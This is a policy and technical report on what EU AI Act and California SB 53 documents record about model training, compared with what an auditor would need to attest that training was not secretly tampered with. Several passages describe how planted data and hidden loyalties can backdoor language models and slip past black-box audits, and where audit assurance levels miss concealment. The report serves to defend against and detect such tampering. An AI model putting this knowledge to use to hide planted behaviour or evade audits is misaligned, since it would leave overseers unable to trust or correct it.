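# What EU and California AI disclosure rules record about model training, compared with what an auditor would need

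## The documents the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both require companies that develop large AI models to record information about those models. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers AI broadly. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers only models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

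Some of the required documents are public, some go to a regulator in confidence, and some stay in the company's files until a regulator asks for them. An outside auditor checking that a company trained a model as it declared, with no secret change to the data, the training steps or the finished model, would probably start with these documents. But lawmakers had other readers in mind, which largely explains what the documents contain.

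### How a developer makes a model

A developer first collects data from web crawls, public datasets, licensed collections, its own users and the output of other models. It filters out unwanted material, such as advertisements or illegal content, and splits the rest into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. In pre-training, an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random, until the model is good at predicting the next token. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

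*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, gives a short example of a training process in which the model makes one pass over a large body of text to learn next-word prediction, then ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. Real training runs have many more steps. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, to recover from a failure or compare versions. A late checkpoint usually becomes the released model, which the developer offers as a download or an online service. Training often continues after release and produces new versions.

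### What the EU requires

The public summary is the document that most people can read. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (the company responsible for it) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The provider fills in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the day it places the model on the EU market, it must publish the summary on its website and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly. Further training on additional data can require an update. A company that modifies someone else's model so much that it becomes a provider itself must also publish a summary, but only of the data it used for the modification.

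The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies the duty to data from every stage of training, including pre-training and post-training, but not to material that a model only looks up while answering a question. Recital 107 of the Act justifies the duty as a way to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" exercise and enforce their rights. The notice adds other groups that the summary is meant to serve: people whose personal data a provider may have used, companies that want to judge whether the data are diverse enough for their product, academic researchers, and customers who want to know whether a provider trained on their data or on the outputs of another model.

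Recital 107 also calls for the summary to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. When the Commission drew up the template, it set out to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which is close to what an auditor of training would most like to see. The Commission presents the template as a "common minimal baseline", so providers may disclose more than it requires.

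Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to keep fuller records than the summary, in the form of up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) sets out the minimum contents, among them the training methods, the key design choices and what the provider optimised the model for. The detail required may depend on the model's size and risk profile. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also give separate information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on top of the model. They need to understand what the model can and cannot do, partly to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists what they must receive.

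The Model Documentation Form combines the material from both annexes. It is part of the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act and that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the chapter commit to documenting everything on the form, though they may use another format. The form indicates whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Providers must give downstream companies their items without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests them, and the Commission limits such requests to items strictly necessary for the task at hand. The recipients must protect trade secrets. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after placing the model on the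 market, which helps anyone who later has to reconstruct what the company declared and when. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information, but they are not obliged to.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence meeting the Act's conditions do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still produce the public summary, which may be the only one of these documents that exists for an exempt model. An auditor might be able to inspect such a model's weights but have no official account of the steps that produced them.

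The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Article 51 presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's guidance, providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

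The Code's Safety and Security chapter offers a way to meet those duties. A signatory writes two documents, mainly for the AI Office: a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk across its models, and a Safety and Security Model Report on the individual model. The chapter also deals with the additional technical documentation that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. In the framework, the company must describe who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing up those roles. The chapter focuses on the harm a model might do, and a record of how the company trained the model matters only as far as it bears on that harm.

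### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside SB 53.

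The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), centres on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

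A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and the use of outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the framework covers the company's frontier models as a group, it does not have to include the history of any particular model.

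Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties for purposes other than its development or evaluation. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and other steps they took under their framework. A developer may put all this in its system card or model card.

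Companies also use powerful models internally, sometimes long before release. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They can cover a model that the company never sells. The EU would not require a public summary for such a model, because its requirement applies only when a company places a model on the market.

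The developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the nature of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It wanted the government and the public to have "timely and accurate information" about serious risks. SB 1047, the predecessor that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. The Future of Privacy Forum lists that requirement among the provisions that SB 53's drafters left out. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks, but its transparency report has no item on training data or training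 steps.

### Dates, signatories and later changes

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission lets these providers omit information from their public summaries if they cannot recover it despite their best efforts, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must state and justify each gap in the summary, but the records of older models may remain permanently incomplete. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

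Signing the Code of Practice is optional. About 26 companies signed at the start (Kroet, 2025), but Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories with no restriction to particular chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still give the AI Office the technical documentation if it places a model on the EU market. But it hasn't agreed to use the code's form, so an auditor comparing several companies could not count on finding the same items in the same place.

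Signing the code also does not prove that a company complies. The code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and EU lawmakers repeated the point in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. Its recitals confirm that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but left the duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged, as the law firm Cooley also concluded. In the chapter on those models, lawmakers changed only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer approve one through a formal implementing act.

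Under SB 53, from 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a company or model falls under the law. The statute also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents, but not in place of its rules on the framework or the transparency report.

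## What it means to attest that a training process was not tampered with

Neither law describes what an auditor would have to do before signing a statement that a company trained a model as declared. Accountants have a general form for such statements on other subjects, and security researchers have proposed the kinds of evidence that AI training would need. Together, the form and the proposed evidence give a standard for judging the EU and California documents.

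### Attestation

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the international rules accountants follow when they examine something other than financial accounts, such as a company's internal controls or its sustainability record. In an attestation engagement, one party, usually the company, measures something against a set of criteria and reports the result. An independent practitioner then gathers evidence and signs a written conclusion on whether the report is free from material misstatement. A misstatement can be deliberate or accidental, can be an omission, and is material if it is big enough to matter to the people relying on the report.

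In its report on AI training, the company might write, "We produced this model from the data and steps in the attached record, and nobody made any other change." The criteria would have to specify how precisely the record must identify the data, what counts as a change, and who may approve one. IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Two auditors might mean different things by "responsibly", so an auditor could not attest that a company trained a model responsibly. An auditor could attest that the training files match a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from each file that change if any part of the file changes.

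The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, but it warns that criteria meant for a regulator may not suit a broader group of readers. An auditor could attest that a company's public summary follows the European Commission's template. But the Commission designed that template for other readers, so someone worried about tampering would learn little from the attestation.

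The practitioner needs enough good evidence, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB considers evidence generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the practitioner obtains it directly, or when someone wrote it down at the time. Internal records are more reliable if the company's controls over them work. The practitioner must also ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, but this confirmation cannot replace other evidence. Vouching for a period is also generally harder than vouching for a single moment. A training run can last for months, so an auditor who arrives at the end has to vouch for a long series of events that no outsider watched.

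The conclusion can offer one of two levels of confidence. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states a positive opinion, for example that the company prepared its report in line with the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and says only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. A practitioner who cannot get the necessary evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Practitioners must also be independent in fact and in appearance, which rules out, for example, fees that depend on the result.

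Disclosure, documentation and certification resemble attestation. Disclosure means publishing information about a model, and documentation means keeping records for a regulator. Neither requires an independent party to check the content. Certification is usually a status that a body grants under a scheme, often for an organisation's procedures as a whole. An information security certificate may show that a company runs certain controls, but it does not establish the history of one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, which is closer to what an attestation of training would involve.

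Software engineers also use the word "attestation", but for a signed statement about software or hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes claims about data, code and settings that a developer signs and ties to the hash of a particular model file. Anyone who downloads the file can confirm that the claims belong to it. The signature shows who made the claims and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. An accountant would treat the claims as the company's own report, which still needs checking.

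### Process integrity

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The idea comes from information security, where integrity is one of three aims, alongside confidentiality and availability. The definition covers the training data, the weights, and the infrastructure used to train and run the model. One part of AI integrity is process integrity, which means that the declared data and steps produced the model, with no secret or unauthorised changes along the way.

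"Secret" and "unauthorised" cover different cases. An engineer who alters a dataset without permission has made an unauthorised change, even if everyone soon learns of it. Management may authorise a change but keep it secret from customers and regulators. Whether a change is secret in this sense depends on what the company declared, so a vague declaration lets the company make more changes without contradicting it.

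A training process has integrity if the company trained the model as it declared, even if the model is unsafe or the training was unlawful. For example, a company could truthfully declare that it trained a model to find weaknesses in software, and that model could be dangerous. It could also truthfully declare that it trained on books it had no right to copy. An employee who quietly removes harmful text from the data might make the model safer, but the company could no longer truthfully say that it trained the model as declared.

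Attesting to process integrity would not rule out compromise by material that an outsider planted in a public source. If the developer unknowingly collects such material, the record of data and steps may be entirely accurate even though the model is compromised in Banerjee and Aarne's sense. But an exact record of the data would let investigators look for the material later.

Testing the finished model may not reveal tampering during training. Black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can reveal a constant bias. But Banerjee and Aarne consider them unlikely to uncover behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances, because a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs. Examining the weights directly can often reveal more, but doing so comprehensively is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges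 Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests rarely detected loyalties that researchers had planted. Inspecting the training data worked better, though subtler data might evade inspection.

To attest that a training process was not tampered with, an auditor needs evidence from the process itself. Tests of the finished model can support the attestation and may give the auditor a reason to look harder, but two models could behave identically in every test even if one of them went through an undeclared stage of training.

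### Whether a document would stay true

Suppose someone secretly altered some of the files used to train a model. The company's statement that it trained the model on "public web pages and licensed books" would still be true, but a list of hashes for the original files would no longer match the altered ones. This suggests that a document is no evidence against tampering if it would stay true after tampering.

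The reasoning is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence:

odds of tampering after seeing the document = odds before × (chance of seeing this document if there was tampering ÷ chance of seeing it if there was none)

If the company would have published the same document whether or not tampering occurred, the document does not change the odds of tampering. Suppose instead that an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 99 that someone tampered with the data, and compares the training files with hashes the company submitted earlier. Untampered files always match. Suppose also that tampering has a 1% chance of escaping the check, perhaps because it happened before anyone computed the hashes. If the files match, the odds of tampering fall to 1 to 9,900.

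Whether tampering makes a document false depends on the kind of tampering. A large undeclared training run would make the reported total computing power wrong, but swapping a few files might not affect that figure at all. Even a document that tampering would make false is useful only if somebody checks it and the person who tampered cannot rewrite it to match. A general description of training can still help an auditor because it records the company's claims, which may conflict with other evidence.

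### The six parts of the claim

The claim that a company trained a model as declared is too broad to check all at once. An auditor can divide it into six parts:

1. **Data:** the records identify exactly which data the company used.
2. **Steps and settings:** the records show what the company did with the data and how it set up the training.
3. **Link to the weights:** the recorded data and steps lead to the weights that the company released.
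4. **Approval:** someone entitled to approve each change did so.
5. **Completeness:** the company left nothing out.
6. **Timing:** the company fixed the records before anyone had a reason to alter them.

The IAASB lets a practitioner give separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, so an auditor could vouch for the data and decline to vouch for the approvals. But if the auditor does not vouch for every part, the claim as a whole remains unproven.

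#### Data

A developer can represent a collection of files with one short code, called a Merkle root, by hashing every file and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, computes a Merkle root from the list of document IDs before training starts. This root would reveal changes to the text only if each ID depends on the text, so an auditor would want hashes of the documents' contents. The record has to be exact because even 250 documents may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, according to research that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

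Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the data in write-once storage, with copies in several places, and periodically recomputing the hashes to check that nothing has changed. The developer should also record the source address and collection time of web data, and which model generated each synthetic sample, since a compromised model could pass its faults on to a successor through the text it writes. Banerjee and Aarne want closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, but say that suppliers need better ways to prove their data are sound.

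#### Steps and settings

Developers filter and alter their data heavily before training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a log of every filter and transformation, which would also help investigators find where a problem entered. For the training itself, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists the code version, the software environment, the type of chip, the start and end times, and the main settings, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). It also lists the random seeds, which are the numbers from which software derives its "random" choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Without the seeds, an auditor who tried to repeat the run would get a different model.

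#### Link to the weights

A company could keep perfect records of a dataset and training steps that it never used for the model it released. Most proposals for checking that the records describe the released model rely on repeating some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats a model's weights as the nearly deterministic result of the training settings, the random seed and the sequence of data. If the developer saves those inputs and regular checkpoints, an auditor can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one, and see whether the result matches the later one.

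*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes the proof a developer would give the trust. For each checkpoint i, from 0 (before training) to T (the final model), the developer would supply (W_i, I_i, A_i). W_i is the model's weights, I_i identifies the data used to reach them, and A_i is extra information such as the state of the optimisation algorithm. The trust would reject the proof if rerunning a stretch of training gave weights too far from those recorded.

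The words "too far" are needed because large training runs are not exactly repeatable. For example, chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, causing small rounding differences that can grow. An auditor has to allow for some difference, but a margin wide enough for untampered runs might also hide minor tampering. Banerjee and Aarne concede that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering, and they call for research on making training repeatable.

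Storage is another problem. A thorough record might hold the weights before and after every step, along with the data batch, the seeds, the optimiser state and the gradients, which are used to calculate each adjustment to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks and know of no scalable solution. One copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. If training took 100,000 steps, saving just the weights after each one would require 200,000 terabytes.

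*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes keeping short fingerprints of the weights, data and optimiser state at each step, which verifiers could later challenge. An ordinary hash cannot show that two sets of weights are nearly the same, because even a tiny difference changes it completely. The proposal therefore adds a different kind of fingerprint for the weights that a verifier could compare geometrically with a checkpoint. The paper presents these designs as sketches.

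Fingerprints alone do not prove that the training happened as recorded. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* also proposes a ledger that links batches of documents to fingerprints of the weights, but the ledger does not check that the developer carried out each calculation correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to add that check with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Records of the data's origin would show which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs would show which batches and updates it actually used. The proofs could also ease the conflict between auditing and trade secrets.

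*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. A model temporarily overfits data it has recently seen, and one of the paper's methods uses this to help a verifier detect whether a given item was part of the training. In experiments, the paper's procedures caught every attack known from earlier work on a related kind of proof. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the protocol does not work when the developer does not know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training. The developer must also disclose its data, weights and code to the verifier, which many companies would resist.

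#### Approval

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to datasets, changes to filtering algorithms, and the release of a new model. Before release, someone independent should confirm that the model matches an authorised checkpoint. A log should record who approved the release, what testing took place and how the company intended the model to behave.

Approval logs are weaker evidence if senior people can override the controls, because executives can be insider threats too. A log might also record that a manager approved a change but not what the manager thought the change was. An auditor would want each approval to include a hash of the exact files or code concerned. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

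#### Completeness

A developer could train first on privately scraped data and then on the declared data, and every record of the declared training would still be accurate. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* therefore treats the absence of other data as a separate claim, to be verified using the chain of checkpoints. If the chain starts from random weights and an auditor can account for every stretch of training between checkpoints up to the released model, there is no room for an undeclared stage. In practice, an auditor may only be able to repeat a sample of these stretches. The chain also omits other models that influenced the result, such as one that generated synthetic data or scored answers during reinforcement learning, and those models would need their own records.

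Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has revealed all its relevant systems, training runs and governance processes. One of their main tools is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained computing could point to an undeclared run. They also suggest random checks of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protection and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. The IAASB also counts a refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence. Proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset is harder than proving that it did, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists proof of non-use as a question for further research.

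#### Timing

A company that learns of a problem with its model may be tempted to alter its training records. A hash chain helps reveal such changes because each log entry includes the hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses a hash chain for its training ledger. A company with full control of the log could still change an entry and rebuild every later one. To make this detectable, it would need to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals during training.

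Choi and colleagues apply a similar idea to the random seed. The developer commits to a seed in a way that others can verify, so it cannot search afterwards for one that makes a false account of the training fit. These methods can show that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that it was accurate on that date. If someone altered a dataset before the developer first hashed it, the hash will match the altered version.

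### How much assurance an audit can give

An auditor's conclusion also depends on how much access the company allows and how much deception the auditor can detect. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe both. The levels apply to audits of a company's safety and security practices generally, but the access at each level includes evidence about training. The feasibility column gives Brundage and colleagues' view in January 2026.

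| Level | Evidence about training | What an audit can detect | What it can miss | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | The company's own statements about its training processes | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Samples of training logs; parts of the training data; records of computing use | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
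| AAL-3, high assurance | Training data; full access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic records of origin | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring; compromised hardware supply chains | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

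An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

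At AAL-1, an auditor would have to take the model's history largely on trust. AAL-2 is more useful, but it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor and that the samples are representative. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance in financial auditing. Reasonable assurance may be too weak for a claim about tampering, because anyone who tampered with training would usually try to hide it.

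How far an auditor can trust a company's records also depends on who might have tampered with the training. If it might have been a single employee or an outside attacker, an honest company's records can be good evidence, especially if that person could not edit them. If it might have been the company's leadership, all the records the company controls are suspect too. AAL-3 would uncover most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by the company.

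For now, an auditor could at most sign a narrower statement, such as "The records we sampled agree with the other evidence we examined, assuming that the company did not deceive us." The IAASB requires a practitioner's report to describe significant limitations where appropriate, so the assumption would have to appear next to the conclusion.

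## Identifying the data a model was trained on

To confirm what data a model was trained on, an auditor has to be able to distinguish the training files from any others, including altered copies. A list of the files' hashes would be enough, but neither the EU nor California requires companies to supply one. An auditor would therefore have to work from descriptions that companies wrote for other readers.

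### The public summary, source by source

Providers must sort their training data by source in section 2 of the European Commission's template for the public summary. For almost every source, the provider ticks whether it used any such data and which types of content the data included (text, images, audio or video). The other details it must give depend on the source.

| Source | What the provider must name | What it only has to describe |
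|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets that someone else compiled | Each large dataset, with a link | The smaller datasets, in general terms |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Nothing | Nothing |
| Other private datasets from third parties | The main ones, if they are already publicly known | The content of the rest |
| Data the provider crawled from the web | Its crawlers, the months of collection, and the domains that supplied the most content | How the crawlers behave; the types of site and content |
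| User data | Nothing | The products and services that collected the data |
| Synthetic data | The generating models that are on the market | Other generating models, including the provider's own unreleased ones |
| Anything else, including data that people labelled | Nothing | The sources and the data, in a short narrative |

Disclosure is most detailed for large public datasets, but a name and a link don't establish exactly which data a provider used. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, consists of many separate snapshots, and a provider can name the archive without saying which snapshots it downloaded. The Commission asks for approximate collection dates only when there is no link. It also does not treat a filtered copy of a dataset as a new dataset, so a provider that discarded most of a public dataset would give the same name and link as one that kept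 all of it, perhaps with a general note on how it chose the parts it used.

A provider that licensed one photo archive would fill in the section on licensed data exactly as a provider that licensed two hundred would. Providers must name other private datasets only when the public already knows the names, so an auditor will rarely learn anything new from them.

A provider that crawls the web itself must list the leading domains in the form "example.com". A site that hosts millions of people's pages or software projects counts as a single entry. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. This could help someone investigating a suspicious website, but it is voluntary.

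The section on user data has separate questions about data from conversations with the provider's AI models and data from its other products. It leaves out customers' data that a provider uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

The rules on synthetic data are short but matter to an auditor. If the model that generated the data is on the market, the provider must name it and link to its own summary, if there is one, so that readers can trace the data's origins further. If the model is unreleased, the provider need only describe it. The description must cover that model's training data only if they are known, and only as far as rights holders need it or to prevent evasion of the other sections. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only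 if both models derive from the same base model. Developers don't have to name their own unreleased models, although these are probably the most likely to share a base with the model in training. Models that only clean or enrich data, for example by captioning images, do not count as sources of synthetic data.

The last category covers all other data, such as books the provider digitised, datasets that people labelled on its behalf, and human feedback for reinforcement learning. Providers therefore describe much of the material that shapes a model's behaviour in a single free-text box.

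The summary must cover post-training data, but the template has no separate place for it. A provider that ticks "yes" for licensed text might have used it among trillions of tokens in pre-training or as a small set of examples in the final round of fine-tuning, where each example could have far more influence. The Commission also does not require the exact mix of sources, so a provider could double the weight of one source and halve another without changing the summary.

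Section 3.2 of the template, on removing illegal content, is the only other part that concerns filtering. The provider describes its measures in general terms, such as blacklists, keyword searches and classifiers. The Commission specifies that these measures "do not include data selection practices", and gives selecting data to make a model more capable as an example. But someone could also tamper with a model through data selection, for example by quietly removing most criticism of a particular company from the training data. This would add no files, and no section of the summary would require the provider to mention the removal.

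If a provider keeps training a released model on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a materially significant change to it. Between updates, the published summary may describe an earlier state of the model.

### What the documentation form adds

The *Model Documentation Form* first describes the data in less detail than the public summary does. Under "data provenance", the provider ticks any of six boxes: web crawling, private datasets from third parties, user data, public datasets, synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, and data collected through other means.

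The narrative fields that follow are more useful. In them, the provider describes how it obtained and selected its data, including the selection that section 3.2 of the summary leaves out. It also describes the methods and resources it used to annotate data, and the models and methods it used to generate synthetic data, with no exception for unreleased models. These descriptions cover testing and validation data as well as training data, so an auditor might learn how the company chose the data it used to evaluate the model. The descriptions are for the AI Office and national authorities.

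A field on curation covers how the provider turned raw data into training data, such as by removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens, or translating sentences back and forth to create variants. Downstream companies receive this field too. In another field, the provider describes any methods it used to detect unsuitable sources. The form's examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider could not lawfully process. The form does not mention checks for planted data, but a provider could include them because the list is open.

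An auditor could use these answers to decide what to investigate. If a company describes two firms that annotated its data and its accounts show payments to a third, the auditor could ask about the third. The auditor could also work out from a description of the filters which logs should exist. But the provider does not have to list its datasets, give their versions or supply their hashes. The form suggests a hash as evidence of authenticity, but only for the finished model. The five narrative fields on data, including one on the data's general characteristics and one on bias, have recommended lengths that total 1,400 words. No company could identify trillions of tokens in that space, though it could attach a list of hashes if asked.

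### What companies have published

Companies were slow to publish summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish began to apply to new models. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, has since kept a running list called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It includes 80 published summaries and another 46 models that, according to the lab's preliminary analysis, need a summary but don't have one.

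The leading companies' summaries are short. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It lists three released OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as generators of synthetic data. It adds that unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models" produced examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, among other purposes. Its two sentences on data made by people state that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create data representing real-world knowledge work. The summary does not name the vendors, give the amount of data or mention human feedback.

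Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has even less on synthetic data. The template calls for the names of the generating models, but Anthropic gives only their kinds, which are speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It discloses that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Reinforcement learning appears only in the list of content types, which includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". The preferences might have come from people, another AI model, or both. If people supplied them, they belong in the section on other sources, but the only source Anthropic describes there is physical texts it acquired.

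Anthropic discloses that it may train on data from employees' use of internal-only versions of its models. An auditor would want to know this because an insider could influence a model through that use without editing a dataset directly.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the domain names that the template calls for. OpenAI lists categories of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. Anthropic gives a similar list and adds that the sites include top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net". For licensed data, the template offers only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. OpenAI also says that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If it did further post-training for a later release, an auditor might be unable to distinguish that release from the first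 using the summary.

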